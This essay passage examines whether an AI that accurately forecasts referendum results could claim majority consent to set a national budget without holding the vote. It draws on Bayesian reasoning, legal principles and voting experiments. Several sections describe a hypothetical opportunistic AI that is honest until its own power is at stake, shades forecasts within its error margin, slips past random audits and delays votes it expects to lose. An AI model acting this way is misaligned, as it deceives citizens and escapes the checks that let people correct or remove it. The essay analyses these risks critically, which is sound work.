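The AI could help fill the empty row in the table by forecasting local votes. If 40 towns voted on whether to let it set their budgets for a year, and its forecasts were typically off by 3 points, its national forecast would be much easier to believe. The town votes would still differ from the national one, because a town could take its budget back after a year and the country would have to wait ten. But they would be far more similar to a vote on AI rule than a parliamentary election is.

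### Whether a good record shows honesty

An AI may correctly predict how people would vote and report something else. Two equally skilled forecasters could differ in honesty. One always reports its real prediction. The other does too, except when its own power is at stake, and then it reports whatever result would give it power. They would publish identical forecasts on 300 votes about other people's power.

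Bayes' rule shows how much citizens can learn from those forecasts:

odds of honesty after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if honest ÷ chance of the record if opportunist).

An honest AI and an opportunist one would have produced the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If citizens initially thought the AI was four times as likely to be honest as opportunist, they should still think so after 300 or 3,000 correct predictions.

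This matters a good deal when the AI announces its majority. Say that citizens put the chance of honesty at 80 percent and think the referendum could go either way. Both kinds of forecaster know the true result. An honest AI announces a majority only if there is one, which is half the time, whereas an opportunist is certain to announce one. The chance of hearing the announcement is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

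A majority exists half the time, and both forecasters then announce it. Since the overall chance of an announcement is 0.6, the chance that the announcement is true is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 percent, even though the AI has never made a mistake. Hearing it should also lower citizens' confidence that the AI is honest from 80 to 67 percent. To end up 95 percent sure of the majority, they would have to start out about 95 percent sure of the AI's honesty.

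*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents economic models in which one agent has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations it benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built. Control of a national budget for ten years would be an unusually good opportunity to do this, especially as the AI would depend less on citizens' trust once it had the money.

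A record can show that a forecaster is honest if it includes occasions when a dishonest one would probably have lied. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) analyses a player who announces an action before choosing it. An honest player always does what they announced, while an opportunistic one may do something else. The 2022 version explains that a player who keeps their word seems more likely to be honest if others expected an opportunistic player to break it.

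The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Suppose the AI predicts that voters will cut its access to their medical records or replace it with a rival in the hospitals. If an opportunistic AI would have lied about such a vote half the time, each truthful forecast doubles the odds that this AI is honest. Five such forecasts would raise the odds from 4:1 to 128:1, and a majority it announced would then be about 99 percent likely to be real.

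But the record is evidence of honesty only if the AI also had a chance of getting away with a lie. If it knows that officials will count the votes on Sunday, even an opportunist has good reason to tell the truth on Saturday. All 300 forecasts in the AI's record were followed by a count. Because the forecast about its own power replaces the count, the record contains no example of how the AI behaves when nobody will check.

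It might help to let the AI's forecasts decide small matters before large ones, as banks and employers often do with people they don't yet know. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that in the equilibria they study, the stakes of a relationship grow over time if the possible conflict of interest is large. Their model fits the AI only loosely, because the hidden interests belong to the person receiving advice. Even with this precaution, a patient, opportunistic AI would behave well until it was trusted with a decision as large as the budget.

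A dishonest forecaster also need not lie by much. If the AI's typical error is 6 points and it believes that support is 49 percent, it can announce 53 percent and claim a majority. If a vote were then held and support was 49 percent, the 4-point miss would look like an ordinary error. If the AI biased every forecast by 4 points, it would take about nine votes to distinguish the bias clearly from chance.

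### A forecast or a vote

The problem for the AI's defenders is that the country needs the forecast to learn the result only when it cannot hold the vote. That is the occasion that matters most, and nobody can check the forecast then.

The expense of voting would be a poor reason to skip this referendum, so it doesn't answer the first difficulty. At $10 per adult, the vote would cost $400 million, which is tiny compared with ten years of a national budget. A cheap forecast could reasonably help parliament decide whether to call a referendum, but parliament can use a forecast that way without handing over control of the budget.

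Some defenders may argue instead that a vote is impossible. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes an American legal doctrine that lets judges hear a case in which they have an interest if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could otherwise decide it. Judges have ruled on their own salaries, for example. By analogy, an AI might have to judge its own support when no disinterested person can act, as in a short emergency. But this argument would apply equally to an inaccurate AI, so the AI's record adds little to it. The country in the example also has a parliament, which could set the budget while officials organised a vote.

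Someone other than the ruler would also have to decide that a vote was impossible, because an AI that predicted it would lose could find reasons to delay it, as Lenin did after losing an election.

### Voting on a random selection

The best reply to the dilemma is that a government can check some forecasts by holding votes. Citizens could never vote on every decision a government takes in a year, but they could vote on a few that officials choose by lot. If the forecasts for those few turn out to be accurate, citizens could rely on forecasts for the rest.

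Suppose the AI publishes forecasts for 600 questions. Officials whom it does not control then draw 60 at random, and the country votes on them. The AI names the right winner in all 60. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If an AI predicts 60 votes without a mistake, its error rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. An AI with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of predicting all 60 correctly. One wrong prediction would raise the limit to about 8 percent. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the country would need 299 votes without a mistake, which would take about 30 years at ten votes a year.

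This scheme improves on an ordinary record because the AI publishes its forecasts without knowing which ones officials will check, so it risks exposure whenever it lies. The votes therefore provide some evidence of honesty as well as skill.

The 5 percent limit applies to the decisive question only if that question could have been drawn from the same pool. If the pool contains questions about library hours and speed limits, 60 correct predictions provide little evidence of accuracy on a vote about who controls the budget. The questions should also be about as closely contested as the decisive one, because almost anyone can predict the winner when 90 percent of voters agree.

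Even with a well-chosen pool, a low error rate can hide the one false forecast an opportunist needs, because the rate is an average. If the AI gains control through one false forecast about its own power and the other 599 are honest, a draw of 60 will miss the false one nine times in ten. The AI's error rate across all 600 would still be under 0.2 percent, which is within the limit.

Officials could make questions that affect the AI's power more likely to be drawn for a vote, much as tax inspectors look harder at returns with large deductions. But if the chance of a vote were 50 percent, the AI would weigh ten years of control against an even chance of exposure, and some opportunistic AIs would take the risk. Only a guaranteed vote would remove that gamble, and the country would then not need the forecast for that question. Random checks could justify relying on forecasts for library hours,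 but they give much less reason to rely on one for a decision that is larger than everything else in the pool.

### Judging one's own cause

Under an old legal principle, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, no one should be the judge in their own case. The AI seems to break this principle by ruling on its own claim to power. Whether an accurate enough record could excuse the AI depends on why the principle exists.

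*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) quotes two reasons for the rule that no one should judge their own case. James Madison wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment". Thomas Hobbes agreed that people favour themselves, but added that a man should not judge his own case even if he were "never so fit", because fairness gives both sides the same advantages, so if one may judge, the other may too. Proof of accuracy might answer Madison's concern about bias, but Hobbes's additional reason concerns standing, meaning whether a person is entitled to decide the matter at all, however well they would decide it.

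English courts apply the principle strictly. In the 1840s the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld a ruling in favour of a canal company, having forgotten that he owned shares in it. In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords set his decision aside, although Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree".

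The most famous recent case involved Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean ruler who lost the plebiscite of 1988. Ten years later he was under arrest in London, and the House of Lords ruled by three to two that he had no immunity. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case to argue against immunity. A new panel set the ruling aside. Browne-Wilkinson (1999), who gave the leading opinion, stressed that he was not accusing Hoffmann of bias, because the connection was enough to disqualify him automatically. In March 1999 a larger panel reheard the appeal and also ruled against Pinochet, on narrower grounds, but Hoffmann's vote still did not count even though his side eventually won.

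An accurate record would not exempt an AI from a rule like this, because the courts did not ask whether Cottenham or Hoffmann had judged well. But a strict rule can still be meant to prevent bias. Courts can seldom measure how an interest affects a judge's thinking, so it may be safer to exclude every interested judge than to examine each one. Lord Campbell also hoped that the canal case would teach lower courts to avoid even the appearance of influence. The cases show that English law can disqualify a judge without proof of bias, but they do not establish that standing is the reason.

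### The case that only bias matters

Vermeule thinks the principle that no one should judge their own cause is a half-truth, because governments break it constantly and often with good reason. American legislators set their own pay, and many draw the boundaries of their own districts. Federal agencies write rules, bring cases under them and decide those cases. Judges rule on the limits of their own power. If judging one's own cause were wrong in itself, all these arrangements would be wrong. He instead treats impartiality as one good to be weighed against expertise, independence, cost and the energy of officials.

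He also endorses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's point that somebody has to decide last, and whoever does is ruling on whether their own view is acceptable. A court that reviews parliament's powers, for example, also settles its own powers. So a critic who objects that the AI is judging its own cause also has to name someone better placed to judge.

If bias is the whole problem, an excellent record could in principle solve it. We distrust interested judges because we cannot see how far their interest sways them. With an AI, we could measure this by comparing its forecasts about its own power with counted votes. If it had been accurate in hundreds of such cases, including many where it did not expect a count, we would have little reason left to distrust its next forecast. We might then have better evidence of its impartiality than we have for any human judge.

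But the examples of tolerated self-judging help the AI less than they seem to, because in most of them other people can step in. Vermeule calls these arrangements substitute protections. When the framers of the American constitution discussed whether a president should be able to pardon traitors, some feared that a guilty president would protect his accomplices. James Wilson replied that Congress could impeach such a president. Members of Congress who vote themselves too much money can be voted out. In the budget example, the substitute protection would be a vote, and the AI has removed it. The AI's case would be much stronger if it took the budget for three months and parliament could take it back at any time.

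### The case that standing matters too

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument that standing matters even among people without bias. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains it with two neighbours who disagree in good faith about where their boundary lies. Neither has to give way, "no matter how good and right-loving" they are, because one person's judgment does not bind another. They need a court, which can make mistakes but whose decision is final because the public has authorised it to decide for everyone.

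Now suppose one neighbour is a surveyor who has measured 300 boundaries without an error. She may well be right about this one too, and the other neighbour would be wise to listen. On Kant's view, she still may not move the fence on her own authority. Her record is good evidence for the court, but the court must decide the dispute.

Enoch, who doubted that hypothetical consent could support political authority, objects to this kind of argument. The surveyor moves the fence because of where the boundary is, not because the opinion is hers. She gives her own opinion no special weight, so it seems unfair to accuse her of claiming authority over her neighbour.

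Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, answers with an analogy to games. A baseball player may choose which legitimate move to make, but she cannot also have the right to decide which moves are legitimate, because players can disagree responsibly about that and the game needs one answer that holds for everybody. A runner who declares herself safe may only be trying to report a fact. But if play continues on her word, she has decided the matter for both teams and denied the other players the same right. Baseball gives the decision to an umpire, and a runner would have to accept the umpire's call even if her own eyesight were perfect.

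Even a very accurate record of predicting votes leaves room for the reasonable disagreement this argument depends on. A defender of the AI could deny this, and perhaps nobody could reasonably doubt that 58 percent would vote yes. But the AI has also decided that 58 percent is enough, that ten years is an acceptable term, and that a predicted majority can replace a counted one. People can reasonably disagree about all three, and the record doesn't show who is right.

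Kant's argument requires public authorisation, though, which a parliament might give without a referendum. The argument also does not protect people who have no public institutions because, as Ripstein explains, Kant allows people who cannot avoid dealing with one another to force each other into a condition with common laws. If a country's government had collapsed, an AI that set up courts and collected taxes might therefore have a respectable Kantian defence, with or without a forecast. In the budget example, however, the AI is displacing a parliament that already has the authority to decide.

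### Two accurate forecasters

Hobbes's point about equality suggests a test that separates accuracy from standing. Two AI systems built by rival companies could have equally perfect records and no bias. Suppose one correctly forecasts that 58 percent of adults would vote to let it set the budget, and the other correctly forecasts 55 percent for itself. Both forecasts can be right, because at least 13 percent of adults would say yes to each system if asked about it alone, but the two systems cannot both set the budget.

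Two AI systems could each accurately forecast majority support for their own rule. If that were enough to entitle a system to rule, each would be entitled to displace the other. The defender might propose forecasting a direct contest between them. That may settle the matter for two systems, but with three, the first could beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, as Condorcet discovered. Somebody then has to decide which contest counts, and neither better forecasts nor a complete absence of bias gives anyone the standing to do so. The principle against judging one's own cause must therefore concern standing as well as bias, at least when the cause is power over other people.

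Accurate forecasts can still be useful to public authorities. The law sometimes lets officials skip a vote whose result is beyond doubt. In British local elections, for example, if there are no more candidates than seats, a returning officer declares them all elected without a poll. The officer is not one of the candidates, and Parliament made the rule before anyone stood.

A country could pass a similar law about forecasts. An electoral commission could be allowed to cancel a minor referendum if independent forecasters predicted at least 80 percent support and had passed random checks on questions of the same kind. Even with a typical error of 12 points, a forecast of 80 percent would be wrong about the winner less than 1 percent of the time. A forecast of 58 percent would be wrong far more often, so the commission would have to hold the vote.

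Under such a law, accuracy would answer doubts about whether the forecasters know what people want, and their independence would answer most doubts about bias. The authority to act on the forecast would come from the law. No such law authorizes the AI in the example, and even a perfect record would not give it the power to make one.

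## What holding a vote does that a correct forecast does not

Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that if all 40 million adults voted on Sunday, 23.2 million would let it set the budget and 16.8 million would refuse. The AI skips the vote and sets the same budget it would have set after winning. Nobody can object that the forecast was wrong or that a vote would have changed the budget, so any remaining objection has to be about skipping the vote.

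Lazar and Manuali's *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) lists six values that democratic institutions serve. Equality means everyone has the same right to contribute to decisions, and authorisation means those who govern get their power from the governed and answer to them for how they use it. Participation is the good of taking part in public life. Conciliation gives losers a reason to accept defeat, transformation changes people's views through contact with opponents, and collective intelligence pools what many people know.

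They use this list to assess proposals for AI models that would represent individual voters, supposing that the models predict well. They grant that such models might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running, but they expect most of the six values to suffer.

### An equal say

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), distinguishes wanting a decision to match one's choice from wanting influence over it. The AI's forecast gives 23.2 million people a decision that matches their choice without giving anyone influence over it. Kolodny doubts that either wish explains why democracy matters, since one vote among millions has almost no influence. He thinks it matters that citizens have an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them, because otherwise some people become the social inferiors of others.

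A referendum meets this standard of equal influence, at least on the day of the vote. The forecast may meet it too, because the 40 million adults are equal in having no influence. Kolodny accepts that a lottery would also treat people equally in this respect. His theory is about people who are subordinate to other people, and an AI is not a person. Lechterman raises the same difficulty with a highly capable AI ruler. It would not live among citizens or receive social privileges from them, so they might remain one another's equals.

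This defence of the AI depends on nobody having influence over it. In practice, somebody trained the AI, maintains it and can change its instructions. If 20 engineers can alter how it weighs hospitals against roads, they have a say over everyone's taxes that the other adults lack. A referendum would let everyone else refuse to live under that influence, though it would not take the influence away from the engineers.

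If the AI answered to no one, the complaint about equality would be much weaker. Lechterman notes that some philosophers then appeal to self-determination, an idea close to Enoch's sovereignty. They argue that people can see their society as their own making only if its policies come from their own agency, and could reasonably feel alienated even from an AI that served their interests well. Lechterman is unsure how much this should weigh against a large reduction in injustice, and suspects that many people would give up some self-determination to get it.

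### A yes that people can refuse or take back

A referendum lets citizens bargain with the AI because it needs their votes. Suppose that pensioners' groups and trade unions dislike the ten-year term, and that just over 3.2 million of the AI's supporters say they will vote no unless the AI cuts it to four. The AI would lose its majority, so it has a reason to negotiate. If it acts on a forecast instead, the same people hold the same opinions but have no votes to bargain with. The AI can still offer four years, but it doesn't have to.

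People can also withhold their votes. In June 2025 Italians voted on proposals to relax the citizenship rules and strengthen workers' rights. The results would count only if at least half the electorate took part. About 30 percent did, after some politicians in the governing parties had encouraged people to stay away, so the proposals failed. A forecaster could also predict low turnout, but staying at home had an effect in Italy because the law set a minimum turnout.

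Even a ruler who is expected to win has to behave differently if a real vote is coming. Parliament keeps its budget staff because the AI might lose, and the ministries prepare for either result. Voters therefore benefit from being able to reject the AI even in years when they re-elect it. A country that relies on the forecast instead has no reason to keep the budget staff, so nobody may be ready to take over when the forecasts later become less accurate or the AI's budgets get worse.

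A vote can also reverse an earlier one. Swiss voters rejected United Nations membership by about three to one in 1986 and approved it in 2002. The AI could repeat its forecast every year and promise to leave if support fell below half. That would be better than a fixed ten-year term, but the AI would still decide whether to keep its promise.

Holding a vote does not guarantee that there will be another. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) describes a November 2024 referendum in Qatar on ending elections to the country's legislative council. The emir had announced the referendum only a few weeks earlier, and 90.6 percent approved. Qataris did consent, but they consented to giving up a way of choosing legislators. A referendum on the AI's budget powers would protect citizens much better if the ballot question included a date for the next referendum.

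### What happens before the count

A referendum campaign gives people a reason to read the proposal, argue about it with their families and perhaps change their minds. Lazar and Manuali object that AI representatives treat people's preferences as fixed, because they extrapolate from earlier answers. Researchers could partly fix this by questioning people repeatedly, but those people would still not have met anyone who disagreed with them. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing an issue from an opponent's side is valuable in itself as well as for the decisions it produces.

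Even a forecast that correctly allows for the campaign leaves people's views as they were. Suppose support is now 65 percent, and the AI correctly predicts that six weeks of argument would reduce it to 58 percent. Without the campaign, 7 percent of adults, or 2.8 million people, still hold a view they would have abandoned. Those who would have stayed in favour have not heard the reasons against, and will be less ready to notice if the budget goes wrong.

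Campaigns also change proposals. A nurse in a mountain district might point out that the AI's funding formula counts patients but not the distance they travel, and would therefore close the only hospital in her valley. Newspapers would report it and the AI might correct the formula. An accurate forecast of 58 percent support for the uncorrected proposal would not fix the formula, and the valley could still lose its hospital. Lazar and Manuali argue more generally that political conflict brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and that people active in public life invent options that nobody can find by combining existing preferences.

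The benefits of holding a vote depend on the campaign. Many voters pay little attention, and people can practise civic virtue on a school board as well as in a referendum. Altman fears that AI will make campaigns much worse. He imagines a vote in a European country in 2029, where AI-generated personas flood online forums and each voter receives a different argument, tailored to their fears. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, but the country has never had a common debate about it. Altman therefore wants a compulsory period of public discussion before any such vote.

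Forecasts can also affect the debate. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the political communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about leaders who learn what the public thinks from AI simulations and then reflect it back to them. If AI forecasts of the country's opinion are published every month, people may start to form their opinions around the forecasts.

### Schmitt and the opinion machine

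In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), the German jurist Carl Schmitt imagined an invention that would let people register their political opinions from home at any time, while a central office read off the total. He denied that this would be an especially intense form of democracy. He thought it would produce a sum of private opinions, whereas public opinion requires people to come together as a public. An AI forecast involves citizens even less than Schmitt's invention would, because they don't have to register their opinions.

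Schmitt criticised the secret ballot, in which each voter marks a paper alone, on much the same grounds that could be used against an AI forecast. If his argument defeats the forecast, it defeats the referendum as well. He preferred acclamation, in which an assembled crowd shouts its approval or rejection. In 1926 he wrote that acclamation could express the people's will at least as well as counting secret votes, and that dictatorial methods could be democratic. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and published defences of Hitler's rule.

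Acclamation is worse than the AI's forecast at registering opposition, because anyone who shouts no does so in front of the neighbours and the police, and the leader decides whether the cheering was loud enough. The forecast at least includes the 16.8 million people who are opposed.

A referendum can be public while keeping each person's vote secret. Everyone gets the same question on the same day, both sides campaign openly, and observers from each side watch the count. The voting booth protects people who vote no from pressure. The forecast is made entirely in private, and citizens learn only the predicted total.

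### What the 42 percent get from losing a vote

If the AI's forecast is correct, a woman who would vote no gets its budget whether or not the country votes. But a vote lets her campaign, watch the count, ask for a recount and prepare for the next referendum. Lazar and Manuali think that a majority vote gives losers a strong reason to accept the result, because everyone can understand the procedure and the losers have just seen it carried out. They add that this reason is not decisive, especially for people who are always in the minority.

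That reason is harder to offer her if a language model supplies the result. Lazar and Manuali point out that nobody can inspect how such a model turns people's views into a verdict, and that the same inputs may produce a different verdict next time. She cannot verify the 58 percent, even if it is correct. She also has to accept being governed by the system that decided against her.

Research on real elections shows that votes help less than this argument implies. *Losers' Consent* (Anderson et al., 2005) found that people who voted for losing parties were generally less satisfied with how democracy worked than people who voted for winners. After the 2020 American presidential election, most Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, despite recounts and dozens of failed lawsuits.

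Experiments can show how much the procedure contributes to people's acceptance of a decision. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson (2012) randomly assigned classes in Swedish secondary schools to different ways of making a real decision. Students thought the decision more legitimate when they had taken part directly. But in a larger set of experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that acceptance depended much more on whether people got the outcome they wanted than on the procedure.

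In a Norwegian survey experiment on a possible referendum about joining the European Union, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2019) found that people were more willing to say the government should follow the result when turnout was high, when the majority was large, and when their own side had won. A real vote of 58 percent for the AI's budget would probably leave many of the 16.8 million opponents unhappy. Without a vote, they would be just as unhappy and would also have good reason to object to how the decision was made.

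### The same rule, chosen and imposed

To test whether choosing a rule changes how people behave under it, researchers have to keep the rule the same and vary only who chose it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) did this in *Institutions and Behavior* with 276 Brown University students. The students played in groups of four, and in each round the computer randomly paired each student with another member of the group.

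Each student in a pair chose whether to cooperate. Each got 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student got 10 and the other got 60. Refusing therefore always earned a student more points, and by the tenth round only about 7 percent cooperated.

The groups then voted on a fine that would reduce the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student earns 2 points more by cooperating if her partner cooperates too, but still loses 30 by cooperating alone. The fine therefore works only if students trust one another, because a student who cares only about points should cooperate only if she is at least 94 percent sure that her partner will.

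After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students knew whether their votes had counted. This let the researchers compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

| How the student voted | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer brought in the fine |
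|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Opponents at first behaved the same in both cases, but in some later rounds they also cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they met more cooperative partners. Overall, Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it, compared with 36 points when the computer imposed it on the same mix of voters.

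The researchers tested whether a successful vote mattered only because students learned from it that others supported the fine. They ran more sessions with 148 new students and told some groups that at least two of the four members had voted for the fine. When the computer then imposed it, 62.5 percent of its supporters cooperated, still well below 82 percent. These groups are the closest to the AI's country, because people knew the rule had considerable support but their votes had not brought it in.

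If 58 percent of a country behaved like the fine's supporters in the main experiment and 42 percent like its opponents, about 65 percent would cooperate under a rule they had chosen and 51 percent under the same rule imposed by a computer. That difference would matter a good deal to a government that relies on people to report their income honestly. But the experiment can't predict the percentages for a real country, because the students were in groups of four, and Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to a state. The computer also acted at random, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when told that their votes were correctly predicted. They might resent an accurate prediction more or less than a random decision.

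Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) review many studies in which people cooperate more under rules they chose, but also a considerable number with no clear effect. They conclude that the effect has not been shown to occur consistently. It was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. In a Swiss experiment, voting increased cooperation, but when other researchers repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules.

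For the 42 percent, the most worrying result in the review is from an experiment by Carlo Gallier (2020). Voting made supporters of a penalty more cooperative, but it made outvoted opponents less cooperative by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The result in Schories (2022), *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, is more encouraging. In that experiment, one group member chose the rule for the rest. When people had elected that member, they cooperated more than they did under an imposed rule, and the gain was largest among those who had opposed the rule chosen. There was no gain when the experimenters picked the member at random. An AI that takes power on the basis of a forecast looks more like the member picked at random than the elected one.

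The effect also seems to depend on the task. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei confirmed the 2010 result with a new statistical method but found no effect in an experiment where people worked for pay that did not depend on anyone else's effort. So a vote may help most with tasks like paying taxes honestly, where people are willing to do their share if others do.

Any gain may not last ten years, either. In *Inherited Institutions*, voting on a rule increased cooperation among the participants who voted but not among those who later inherited the rule. In the budget example, a citizen who turns 18 in the sixth year was 12 when the country would have voted. Even a real referendum might do little to make the budget feel like her own, which is another reason to vote more often.

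### What people give up to decide for themselves

Many people want to make their own decisions even when they lose something by it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how strong this preference is. Each participant could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner. Whoever had control chose between two versions of the project and decided how much to spend on its success. The partner never preferred the same version as the participant.

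Participants stated the lowest effort from the partner that would make them give up control. At that level, they should have been indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. Each option amounted to a lottery with a given chance of a given payment. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers showed participants both lotteries without mentioning the project and asked what guaranteed payment they would value as much as each one.

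Bartling and colleagues report that participants valued the lottery from handing over control 16.7 percent more, on average, than the lottery from keeping it. Someone who cared only about the payments would have valued the two equally. If keeping control gave a participant a lottery worth $10 to her, she would give up control only for one worth about $11.70, so she valued deciding for herself at about $1.70. Most participants put some value on deciding for themselves, and the amount rose with the stakes.

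Participants also put a higher price on control when their partner's interests were closer to their own. So they were not holding on to control only because they feared the partner would choose something they disliked. This suggests that someone can have a reason to want a decision back even if another person would make it the same way.

But this evidence is about people who control a whole decision, whereas a voter has one vote among 40 million. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) found the same preference for control in France and Japan and tested three explanations for it. Self-reliance had a significant effect, but a wish for power and a wish to be independent of others did not. A national referendum offers voters very little self-reliance, since the result depends almost entirely on other people.

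Most Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll wanted humans to make all major public decisions, so people also seem to care about who decides. But some respondents may expect an AI to decide badly. Pollsters could test this better by telling people that an AI had predicted the result of a referendum exactly, and asking whether they still wanted to hold the referendum.

### If a vote matters only for its results

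Some philosophers would say the country has lost nothing intrinsically valuable by skipping the vote. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Richard Arneson argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless their having it leads to the best results. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares democracy to a hammer and thinks we should feel free to use a better tool if we find one.

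If democracy is valuable only for its results, and the budget is the same either way, the forecast saves the cost of a referendum and six weeks of argument. Lechterman thinks that people who hold this view would also have a duty to hand over power to an AI if it could overcome problems such as bias and hacking and reliably govern better than people do.

But this argument cannot show that the AI's forecast justifies its rule. Suppose one system would set excellent budgets that only 40 percent of people would vote for, and another would set poor ones that 58 percent would vote for. Arneson and Brennan have reason to prefer the excellent budgets. A forecast of majority support might be some evidence that a budget is good, or that people will pay their taxes without much trouble, but the results would have to justify the rule. An AI that defends itself this way no longer claims to have anything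 like the people's consent, and it would need to show that it had set good budgets rather than that it had predicted votes accurately.

Someone who cares only about results might still want the referendum. If people pay their taxes more willingly under a government they chose, the vote may be worth holding, although the experiments leave this uncertain. Campaigns also bring mistakes such as the closed hospital to light. Popper, who made the best case for testable forecasts, defended democracy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) mainly as a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. The AI can correctly predict that 58 percent would say yes on Sunday and still set terrible budgets in the sixth year, and the country would then need a way to remove it.
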